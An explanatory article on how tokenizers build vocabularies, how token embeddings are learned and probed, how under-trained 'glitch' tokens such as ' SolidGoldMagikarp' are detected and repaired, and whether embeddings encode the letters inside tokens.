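# Tokenizers, token embeddings and what language models know about the letters inside their tokens

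## How text becomes tokens and tokens become vectors

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word, or sometimes only a few bytes. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. A word such as "cat" normally enters the model as a single number, so the model doesn't receive its three letters.

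Language models can still spell many of the words they receive in this form. Researchers have found information about letters, word length and word structure in the vectors, but they disagree about where it comes from and whether the models use it. Most of the evidence comes from measuring tokens and vectors, so the details of how both are made matter.

### Building a vocabulary by merging

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, note that "tokenization" refers both to creating the vocabulary and to splitting text with it. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method, does both with one ordered list of rules. Gage published it in 1994 as a compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, which typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to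 50,000 whole words and could not produce any word outside it.

The procedure starts from single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it appears, and records the merge as a rule. It then repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose beforehand, which equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. Pairs never cross a word boundary, so the program can work from a list of words, each weighted by its frequency.

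An example corpus contains 36 words: "cat" ten times, "bat" five times, "ban" twelve times, "ran" four times and "cats" five times. The pair counts change as follows.

| Pair | At the start | After merging a+t | After merging a+n |
|---|---|---|---|
| a+t | 20 | – | – |
| b+a | 17 | 12 | – |
| a+n | 16 | 16 | – |
| c+a | 15 | – | – |
| t+s | 5 | – | – |
| r+a | 4 | 4 | – |
| c+at | – | 15 | 15 |
| b+at | – | 5 | 5 |
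| at+s | – | 5 | 5 |
| b+an | – | – | 12 |
| r+an | – | – | 4 |

The pair a+t leads with 20 occurrences (ten in "cat", five in "bat", five in "cats"), so the first merge rule joins a and t into "at". The program then recounts the pairs. The count for b+a falls from 17 to the 12 in "ban", because the a in the five occurrences of "bat" now belongs to "at". The pair a+n, still at 16, therefore becomes the second rule. A program that worked down the first column without recounting would have merged b+a instead. After another recount, c+at leads with 15 and becomes the third rule.

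After three merges, the corpus is split into cat, b·at, b·an, r·an and cat·s, and the vocabulary has ten entries: seven letters plus "at", "an" and "cat". The vocabulary includes "cat" but not "ban", the most frequent word, because occurrences of "cats" also counted toward "cat". A fourth merge would add "ban".

To split a word, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the rules in the order it recorded them. For "cats" it starts with c·a·t·s. The rule a+t gives c·at·s, a+n has nothing to join, and c+at gives cat·s, so the word becomes two tokens. The word "can", which did not occur in the corpus, starts as c·a·n. Only a+n applies, so "can" becomes two tokens, c·an, even though "cat" is a single token.

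The rules must be applied in order, because c+at cannot apply until a+t has produced an "at". The code in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) picks the pair with the earliest rule on each pass, regardless of how often that pair occurs in the new text. Splitting is therefore systematic, which may be one source of the letter information in the vectors.

Merging can also leave tokens in the vocabulary that hardly any text produces. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which BPE later merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred in their training text. Leftover entries like this are one way for a model to end up with under-trained tokens.

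Two other methods are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text rather than the most frequent pair. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes the tokens whose removal least lowers that likelihood.

### Bytes, spaces and capitals

The toy tokenizer fails on any word with an h in it because its corpus had none. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), most current open models avoid this problem by using either byte-level BPE or a tokenizer that falls back on bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores each character as one to four bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. A vocabulary that starts from those 256 values can encode any string, including Korean text and emoji, byte by byte if necessary. Merges then add the longer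 entries. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Vocabularies have since grown much larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 262,144 entries for Google's Gemma 3 and 199,998 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both released in 2025.

Tokenizers also split the text before BPE merges anything. GPT-2's developers noticed that plain BPE used vocabulary slots on many versions of a common word, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore wrote a pattern that first separates letters, digits and punctuation, and BPE cannot merge across these splits. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) analyzes the pattern of a later OpenAI tokenizer, cl100k, which Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also adopted. This pattern joins a space to the word after it and splits digits into groups of up to three. When a quotation opens with a single quote mark and the word "Does", the pattern wrongly treats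 the quote mark and the D as a contraction, as in "he'd", and leaves "oes" as a separate piece.

Because the space is joined to the following word, "cat" at the start of a line and " cat" in the middle of a sentence are different strings. These two and "Cat" can all have separate entries with separate vectors, which matters for all work on letters in tokens. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted these variants in cl100k. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. It stores 771 of those in all six possible forms (lower case, initial capital or all capitals, each with or without a space). Land and Meister also found 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and two or more in the other. For example, " together" may be one entry while "together" without the space splits into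 "to" and "gether".

Near duplicates, counting plurals, make up 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2 and 46% of Claude 2.1's, according to *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024).

Tokenizers conventionally have separate entries for variants of the same word, but they don't have to. Land and Meister tested schemes in which special tokens mark word boundaries and capitals, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share one entry. They drew partly on attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models. Small models trained with these markers predicted English and Russian text slightly better than models with conventional tokenizers, but did no better on Korean. Land and Meister could not fully separate the benefit of sharing entries from the benefit of marking boundaries, so the gain is only suggestive evidence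 that duplicate entries harm a model's performance.

### From numbers to vectors

Suppose the toy tokenizer numbers its entries in the order it acquired them: a is 0, b is 1, c is 2, n is 3, r is 4, s is 5, t is 6, "at" is 7, "an" is 8 and "cat" is 9. Then "cats" becomes 9, 5 and "bat" becomes 1, 7. Recovering the letters 2, 0 and 6 from the number 9 requires the tokenizer's list, which the model does not have. Real tokenizers number their entries in much the same way. In GPT-2, the numbers below 256 stand for single bytes, and the rest are assigned to merges in order. Karpathy and Turgutlu give the examples " the", which is 262, " is", which is 318, and " at", which is 379. A low number therefore indicates an early merge and a frequent string, but not how the string is spelled.

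The model uses a token's number to look up a row in the embedding matrix, not as a quantity. This matrix is a table with one row per vocabulary entry. If the vocabulary has *V* entries and each vector has *d* values, the matrix *E* has *V* rows and *d* columns, and the token embedding of token *i* is row *i*. Renumbering the tokens and reordering the rows to match would not change any prediction. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026), a study of how to shrink models by removing unused tokens, relies on this property. The trimmed tokenizer gives tokens new numbers, each new number maps to the token's original row, and the weights stay the same.

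The embedding table can take up a large share of a small model's parameters. In *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a Spanish-language model with 42 million parameters, the table has 16,384 rows of 512 values, or 8.4 million parameters, a fifth of the total. The columns have no preset meaning. Anthropic's tutorial *tokens and embeddings* first gives "cat" two made-up coordinates, for cuteness and size, then shows a realistic vector of 4,096 unlabeled values. Unless developers copy embeddings from another model, the rows start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Any information about spelling in a row must therefore come from training.

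The token embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. Context comes in through the layers, which in current models number in the dozens. At each position in the text the model holds a vector, the hidden state. It begins as the token embedding (in some models with information about position added), and each layer computes an update and adds it:

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + update computed by the layer

Part of the update depends on the hidden states at other positions, though GPT-style models use only earlier positions. The vector at the position of "s" in cat·s can therefore come to represent the plural "cats", even though the token embedding of "s" has nothing to do with cats.

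After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state *h* into a score for every token. Like the embedding matrix, it has one row per vocabulary entry. The score *s*ⱼ of token *j* is the dot product of row *u*ⱼ with *h*, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, *p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ). Some models, such as *VectraYX-Nano*, reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix. In those models, a regularity in the matrix may have arisen because it helped to represent a token as input or because it helped to predict the token as output, and which one can't be determined from the matrix alone.

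### Comparing vectors

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them value by value and adds up the results. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3) it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. It grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement, so researchers often divide by both lengths to get the cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Both vectors here have length 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5, and their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as *a* but points the same way, so its cosine similarity to *a* is 1. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to *a* and has a cosine similarity of 0 to it, while vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1.

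Schäfer and colleagues used this measure to compare tokens that differ only in their number. They gave every entry in a 16,000-entry vocabulary a twin, then randomly replaced each token in the training text with one of the two. The twins began with unrelated random vectors. After training, their average cosine similarity was around 0.8, and it was higher for frequent tokens. Two independent random vectors of the same size (768 values) typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Nothing in the training data marked which tokens were twins, so they evidently received similar updates because they appeared in similar contexts. Word2vec, a much simpler model, aligned them even more closely.

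The experiment shows how vectors can come to reflect a relation between strings that isn't visible in the token numbers. But the model with twins needed roughly 17% more data to do as well as the model without them. Real variants such as "now" and "Now" also aren't exact twins. When Schäfer and colleagues merged these natural near duplicates into single entries, performance got considerably worse, so the difference between them is apparently useful to the model.

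Differences between vectors can be informative too. If "cat" is (3, 4) and "cats" is (4, 6), while "bat" is (5, 1) and "bats" is (6, 3), subtracting the singular from the plural gives (1, 2) both times. This shared offset is a direction in the space that leads from singular to plural, so "cats" − "cat" + "bat" predicts "bats". With real embeddings the offsets are only roughly parallel, so researchers average them over many word pairs or look for the token nearest to the predicted point. Any vector *w* also defines a direction, even if it doesn't come from word pairs, and the dot product *w* · *x* gives the position of a token *x* along it. If tokens that contain a c tended to lie far along some *w* and other tokens did not, *w* would be a direction for the letter c.

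### Probes, held-out tokens and baselines

Looking for such a direction by hand in 4,096 dimensions is hopeless. A probe automates the search. In the definition that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives in a critical review of the method, a researcher trains a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. The model itself stays fixed. A linear probe has the form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes as

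*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the vector under test, *W* and *b* are the values that the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into an answer, for example "contains a c" when the sum exceeds zero. For a yes-or-no property *W* is a single direction, and the probe draws one flat boundary across the space. A nonlinear probe puts at least one extra layer of computation in between, and can then handle patterns that no flat boundary separates, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two values is positive.

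A linear probe on vectors of 4,096 values can fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 tokens, even a random one, so a good fit to the training examples doesn't show that the vectors encode the information. Researchers therefore train the probe on some tokens and test it on others, and they count information as recoverable only if the probe predicts it for the held-out tokens. If "cat" is in the training set and " cat" is held out, however, the probe may get " cat" right merely because the two vectors are close. Holding out sentences is not enough when probing hidden states, because the same token can appear in both the training and held-out sentences.

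The score needs care as well. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when a property is rare. Say that 100 of 1,000 held-out tokens contain a k. A probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate and useless. Another probe answers "yes" for 80 tokens and is right about 60 of them. Its accuracy is 94%, which looks like a small gain. The F1 score ignores the easy negatives and combines precision (60 of 80, or 0.75) with recall (60 of 100, or 0.6):

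F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

The probe that always answers "no" scores 0 by this measure. Many studies instead use equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A probe's score means little without a baseline, which is the score a predictor gets without the information being tested. One common baseline trains the same probe on random vectors instead of the real embeddings. Another uses only word length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, and a probe for the letter e could do fairly well by detecting length. Baselines matter most for large nonlinear probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the concern, raised by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, that a large enough probe may learn the task by itself, so that a high score reflects the probe's abilities more than the contents of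 the vectors. A low score may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

### From a successful probe to a used property

A probe is something the researcher adds. If it succeeds, the information can be extracted, but the model's own later layers may never extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives "leftover" information from earlier processing as one example.

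*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used small networks and synthetic data to test whether probes can recover a property that a network doesn't use. The researchers controlled whether the property mattered to the task. Probes recovered it well above chance even when it was random noise that couldn't help the network. Shrinking the networks' representations lowered the probes' accuracy but not accuracy on the task, which suggests that the networks hadn't relied on the property. The same could be true of spelling. Many English words that end in "ly" are adverbs, so a vector that marks a token as an adverb would let a probe guess the token's spelling above chance even if the model never used the spelling.

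An intervention tests use directly. The researcher changes a vector inside the model, lets the remaining layers run, and observes the output. To erase a direction *w* from a vector *x*, for instance, one subtracts the part of *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − ((*w* · *x*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

With *x* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), removing the part of *x* that lies along *w* leaves (0, 4). If *w* is a direction for the letter c and the model no longer gives c as the first letter of "cat" after this removal, the model probably used that direction.

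Interventions need controls too. Erasing a random direction of the same size should have less effect than erasing the target direction, and the model should keep its unrelated abilities. Otherwise, the intervention may have just damaged the model. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the same information may also be stored in directions that the intervention did not change.

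Claims about letters in vectors thus come in several strengths, and four questions keep them apart:

1. Is the regularity there in the token strings? One can check this by counting, without any model: how many tokens begin with s, or how often a word and its plural are both in the vocabulary.
2. Is it recoverable from the vectors? This takes a probe or a similar test that beats its baselines on held-out tokens.
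3. What produces it? Candidates include the contexts in which tokens occur, the systematic way in which a tokenizer splits related words, and passages in the training text that spell words out. To choose between them, researchers have to vary the training data or the tokenizer and measure again.
4. Is it used? Only an intervention that alters the information and changes the output in the expected way gives good grounds for a yes.

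## Finding rarely trained tokens and word clusters in the embedding matrix

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* recounts that most clusters were groups of more or less related words, but a few odd strings kept turning up nearest to the cluster centres. Many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 away from it, and " attRot" and "PsyNetMessage" were at almost the same distance. The pair's first post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), describes their initial, mistaken guess that these tokens had the shortest vectors.

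The GPT models of the time mostly failed to repeat these strings. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute", according to *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0, according to the abstract of the first post. The model always picks the most likely token at that setting, so its answers should not vary.

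*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp* offers a geometric explanation for the model's failure to repeat odd tokens. Suppose the unembedding row of an odd token is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, with positive weights that sum to 1. For any hidden state *h*, the odd token's score is then the same weighted average of those tokens' scores, so at least one of them always scores as high or higher. At temperature 0, the model would never produce the odd token. It was only a conjecture that the odd tokens' rows lay inside the cloud of other rows in this way.

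The origin of these odd tokens is better established. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced several of them to a chart of the most prolific posters on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger numbers. One poster, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts, and " davidjl" became a single token. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". A string that is frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model gets a vocabulary entry, but its vector gets almost no training. *Glitch Token Catalog* supports this account with token counts from 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known odd ones.

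### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these observations into a procedure that works on any model with public weights. They first set aside two groups of vocabulary entries, because they can't automatically write test prompts for them. The first group is partial UTF-8 sequences, bytes that make up only part of a character. The second is unreachable tokens, which they find by turning each token into its string, tokenizing the string again and checking whether the same token comes back. If a developer added "ba" by hand to the toy vocabulary of the previous section, the tokenizer would still split that string into b·a, because no merge rule produces "ba". Cohere's Command R models had over 1,400 unreachable emoji entries.

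The next step computes an indicator for each remaining token. It relies on how training treats tokens that never occur. At every step the model scores the whole vocabulary, and training corrects every row of the unembedding matrix. In its simplest form, the correction to row *u*ⱼ is

Δ*u*ⱼ = η (*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) *h*

where η is a small step size, *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gave to token *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 if *j* really comes next and 0 otherwise. For an unused token *y*ⱼ is always 0, so each step subtracts a small multiple of the current hidden state. Hidden states vary, but their average isn't zero, and over many steps the subtractions add up to a push away from that average. All unused tokens get nearly the same push. Their rows start out random and end up pointing in similar directions, much as the artificial twins of Schäfer and colleagues did after similar updates. Land and Bartolo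 call this account a working hypothesis.

To use it, they take tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved or bytes that never occur in UTF-8. They average the rows of these tokens into a reference vector *u*ref, and compute for every token

indicator(*j*) = 1 − cos(*u*ⱼ, *u*ref)

A value near zero marks a candidate. If the model has a separate input embedding matrix, Land and Bartolo use a simpler indicator and look for short input vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins had dropped this idea. An input row changes only when its token occurs in the text, apart from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step. Multiplying a vector by 0.9999 at each step leaves less than 0.005% of it after 100,000 steps. Without decay, an unused row stays at its starting value, which is usually small. The indicator depends on training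 details. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affects only the rows in use, so unused rows are short but not near zero.

In some models, especially Google's Gemma, all rows resemble each other, which could hide the direction specific to unused tokens. A component *c* that every row shares adds the same amount, *c* · *h*, to every score, so softmax cancels it and the output doesn't change. Land and Bartolo tried removing this component, either by subtracting the average row or by erasing the direction along which the rows vary most, but neither helped consistently. For Gemma 2B, the uncorrected indicator led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, and the two corrections led to 3,310 and 2,889. For GPT-2 Medium, all three led to 49.

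To confirm which tokens are rarely trained, the researchers take the 2% with the most suspicious indicators and insert each one into three repetitive prompts, one of which shows a device that has already echoed the token many times. The model assigns an ordinary token a high probability of coming next. A token is confirmed as rarely trained if its probability stays below 1% in all three prompts.

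OLMo v1.7 is an open model, so the indicators could be checked against its training data. They tracked how often each token had occurred in training, from unseen to extremely common tokens. Prompting with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as rarely trained, while prompting with only the 2% ranked highest by the indicators confirmed 175, so the shortcut misses few. This check is the best evidence that one can infer a token's training frequency from its vector.

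| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
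| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

Land and Bartolo put the typical share at 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. These figures are minimums, particularly for Qwen1.5, where 83% of the tested tokens failed and the 2% cutoff probably left many more untested. The differences between models fit the mismatch explanation. GPT-NeoX has the fewest confirmed tokens in the table, and its developers built its tokenizer from the same dataset they trained the model on. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on GPT-J's list but not on GPT-2's.

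The tokenizer data for the code model StarCoder2 is public, so the researchers could trace tokens to their exact sources. Several long tokens came from a single document that used run-together placeholder text to illustrate the maximum length of Java variable names.

The two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size, but the smaller model has four times as many confirmed tokens. Prompting evidently also measures how well a model handles a poor vector, which can't be determined from the vector alone.

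### How common they are now, and a repair

Later studies mostly define glitch tokens by behaviour, which gives much higher counts. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and give its length. They counted any token that failed at least one task as a glitch token, and found 7,895 among 182,517 tokens, or 4.3%. They found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, and built a detector, GlitchHunter, that searches for these clusters. Its precision reached 99.44%, but its average recall was 63.20%, so it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average.

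*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, January 2025) describes tests in which the DeepSeek models mistook " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression. The broadest recent figures come from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models on the same three tasks for every token in their vocabularies. The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in the older Mistral-7B.

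Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained. A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters, and about a fifth of the failures were on length alone. The repetition test is closer to Land and Bartolo's, and 6.8% to 9.6% of tokens failed it. That is still far more than Land and Bartolo's method finds. Their method confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while 11,733 failed repetition in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues tested every entry and accepted only an exact copy, whereas Land and Bartolo tested 2% of the vocabulary and gave the model many chances to copy each token. The problem clearly persists in 2026 models, but the share of under-trained tokens could range from a fraction of a percent to several percent.

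Tang and colleagues looked for a repair that wouldn't change the model's weights. They first tried deleting the merge rule that produces a glitch token, so that its string reaches the model in smaller pieces. This fixed 41% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. For example, the tokenizer can't build the normal token "Infrastructure" without first building the glitch token "rastructure".

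GlitchPatch keeps the merge rules and replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has finished. For each glitch token, it searches the vocabulary for sequences of normal tokens that yield the same bytes, tries the most promising ones in prompts, and stores the best in a table. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the program substitutes the stored sequence. "Infrastructure" is unaffected because its number isn't in the table. On average, the method fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced the failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. GlitchCleaner, the best of three earlier repairs that intervene inside the model, fixed 70.7%.

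The replacement keeps the characters the same and changes only the vectors, so the improvement indicates that the problem is in the token rather than the string. Part of the gain in spelling and length may come from giving the model shorter pieces that it is known to spell correctly. But splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them in the three models tested, and GlitchPatch also raised average accuracy on other tasks from 45.2% to 67.8%. These tasks were answering questions about names, copying text and completing code identifiers that contained glitch tokens.

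### Word clusters in the unembedding matrix

Rows that point in similar directions can also reveal groups of related tokens. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, published in May 2026, looked for such groups with singular value decomposition (SVD). This method splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern has a direction in the space of hidden states, a number for every token that gives its share in the pattern, and an overall strength, the singular value. In symbols,

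*W* = σ₁ *a*₁*b*₁ᵀ + σ₂ *a*₂*b*₂ᵀ + …

where *b*ᵢ is the direction, *a*ᵢ lists the tokens' shares and σᵢ is the strength.

Suppose an unembedding matrix has four rows: "cat" and "cats" are both (3, 3), and "if" and "or" are both (1, −1). The first pattern has the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, and a strength of 6. Only "cat" and "cats" have a share in it. The second has the direction (1, −1), also scaled to length 1, and a strength of 2, and only "if" and "or" have a share in it. A hidden state of (1, 1) gives "cat" and "cats" a score of 6 and "if" and "or" a score of 0. Listing the tokens with the largest shares in a pattern therefore shows which words score highest when the hidden state points in that pattern's direction.

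Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest SVD patterns in three models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest pattern consists of punctuation and small words such as "and" and "the". Others group words in capitals ("INTERNAL", "VALID", "RESULT"), programming terms ("Arguments", "Dependencies", "Errors"), Chinese characters, or plural nouns such as "pizzas" and "scooters". The tokens in several of these groups share a written form as much as a topic. Gemma-2-2B has patterns for French plural adjectives and for adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably", and some of the tightest patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B consist of Korean characters. The lists leave out half of each pattern, because Miyashita's code prints only the tokens at the positive end and the sign of an SVD pattern is arbitrary.

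The strongest pattern in Gemma-2-2B contains English words with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century, such as "itſelf", "Houſe" and "Majeſty". The rows of its top tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large volume of old books. He makes a similar inference about Qwen, where some strong patterns contain words he considered too offensive to print. He attributes strong patterns to text that is over-represented in the training data, and glitch tokens to text that is under-represented.

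The long-s words are a good test of this claim, because Land and Bartolo found many tokens with a long s in the first Gemma models and classed them as under-trained. The SVD result is consistent with that classification. If *n* rows of length *r* all point the same way, they produce a pattern of strength *r*√*n*, so 2,500 unused tokens with rows of length 1 would give a strength of 50. The high similarity is also more likely if the tokens were unused. "Majeſty", "ſeveral" and "themſelves" occur in different contexts, so training on them often should have given them more distinct vectors. The words must have been frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, or they wouldn't have vocabulary entries, but that text may have differed from the model's training data.

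Miyashita's detector for glitch tokens does not settle the matter. It adds up each token's share in every pattern, weighted by the pattern's strength, and flags tokens with low totals. In GPT-OSS-120B it flagged reserved entries, Chinese lottery spam and a known glitch token. In Gemma the lowest totals belonged mostly to single characters and control codes, not to long-s words. But a large group of unused tokens would create a strong pattern and get high totals, so the detector could miss them. Its cutoff, two standard deviations below the average, also flags a few percent of almost any vocabulary, so the 4.88% it flagged in GPT-OSS-120B is not an estimate of how many tokens are under-trained.

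The over-representation claim is therefore unproven, and probably wrong for Gemma. Counting the tokens in the training text, as Land and Bartolo did for OLMo, would settle the question, but that text is not public. The Qwen words are even harder to judge because Miyashita withheld them. The lottery spam does show that unsavoury strings can be in the vocabulary and still look under-trained.

### Languages and translations among neighbouring vectors

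Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, examined the input embeddings of two multilingual models of similar size, XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL. They labelled each token by its main type of character, such as Latin, Cyrillic or numerals, and trained linear probes on balanced sets to tell each category from the rest. On held-out tokens, the probes averaged 99.2% accuracy for XLM-R and 93.3% for mT5, against a baseline of 50%. Context is enough to explain why a token's writing system can be recovered from its embedding, since Greek tokens, for example, mostly occur next to other Greek tokens.

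The two models differ much more in which tokens lie close together. A token's 50 nearest neighbours span an average of 1.64 character categories in XLM-R and 7.61 in mT5. For the Swedish word "när" ("when"), XLM-R's neighbours are mostly other Swedish words, while mT5's include the English "when", the Spanish "cuando" and the French "quand", even though mT5 was trained without matched translations. Some of mT5's neighbours are also spelled alike, such as "Comment", "Kommentar" and the fragment "omentário", so closeness in meaning is hard to separate from closeness in spelling where languages share roots.

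Models of the same family agree more on a token's nearest neighbours than models of different families. Two sizes of XLM-R share up to 60 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours, the mT5 models share 20 to 30, and the smallest BLOOM model shares only 5 to 10 with the XLM-R and mT5 models. Wen-Yi and Mimno call their study descriptive. The families differ in training data, architecture and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the difference.

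Wen-Yi and Mimno sorted tokens by writing system because many strings belong to no single language. The token "war" is a noun in English and means "was" in German. The neighbours of its row can show which uses appeared in the training text, but not which one the model uses in a given sentence.

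## Testing whether a token's vector reveals its letters

A token's letters should be harder to infer from its contexts than its writing system is. "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar sentences but have no letters in common, while "cat" and "cart" share three letters but little else. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether token embeddings contain information about letters anyway. Later researchers have reused and corrected their design.

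### One probe per letter

Kaushal and Mahowald trained 26 probes on each model's embeddings, one for each letter of the English alphabet. The probe for c predicts whether a token contains a c, in upper or lower case. Its only input is the token's embedding, without context or processing by the model's layers. Each probe is a small nonlinear network, so a good score shows that the embeddings contain this information in some form, but not that it lies along a single direction.

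The researchers used only tokens made up entirely of English letters, apart from the marker for a leading space or for the continuation of a word. Some letters, such as z, appear in few tokens, so for each letter they kept the tokens that contain it and drew an equal number at random from the rest. About 80% of these tokens went into the training set and 20% into the test set. Tokens with the same lemma, or dictionary form, always went into the same set, so a probe trained on "cats" was never tested on "cat". Related words with different lemmas could still be split between the two sets. For example, "select" and "selectively" share six letters and much of their meaning.

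The controls are the same probes trained on fixed random vectors. The scores are macro-F1, which normally means the average of the F1 scores for "contains the letter" and "doesn't contain it". On balanced data, random guessing scores about 50. A probe that always gives the same answer scores 33 (67 for that answer and 0 for the other), which may be why several controls score below 50.

| Embeddings | F1 | F1 with random vectors |
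|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 48.36 |
| RoBERTa | 86.41 | 47.33 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 52.31 |
| BERT, cased | 78.50 | 47.08 |
| BERT, uncased | 77.48 | 49.37 |
| GloVe, 300 values | 67.57 | 49.57 |
| GloVe, 100 values | 66.04 | 50.33 |
| LXMERT | 62.40 | 53.92 |

RoBERTa is the same type of model as BERT, LXMERT was trained on images as well as text, and GloVe is an older method that computes one vector per whole word from the words that occur near it. Each score is an average over five splits. The standard deviation between splits was 0.83 for GPT-J and between 2 and 3.4 for GPT-2, RoBERTa and the two BERT models, so chance differences between splits can't explain why these models scored higher than the controls.

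GPT-J and GPT-2 have the same vocabulary, so the nine-point gap between their scores must come from the vectors rather than the strings. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters to GPT-2's 124 million, and Kaushal and Mahowald note that larger models trained on more text generally did better. But size doesn't explain all the differences, since RoBERTa scored eight points higher than BERT, which is about the same size. The researchers suspect that part of this gap comes from RoBERTa's tokenizer, which is based on GPT-2's and splits a word differently depending on whether a space precedes it.

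They repeated the test on Multilingual BART, whose vocabulary covers many languages. The probes scored 81.37 for Cyrillic letters, 80.95 for Latin, 78.61 for Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and 76.37 for Arabic, while the controls scored between 39 and 52. This test was easier because it did not keep tokens with the same lemma in the same split. The ranking of the scripts is unreliable, since the Arabic score had a standard deviation of 10.5 across splits.

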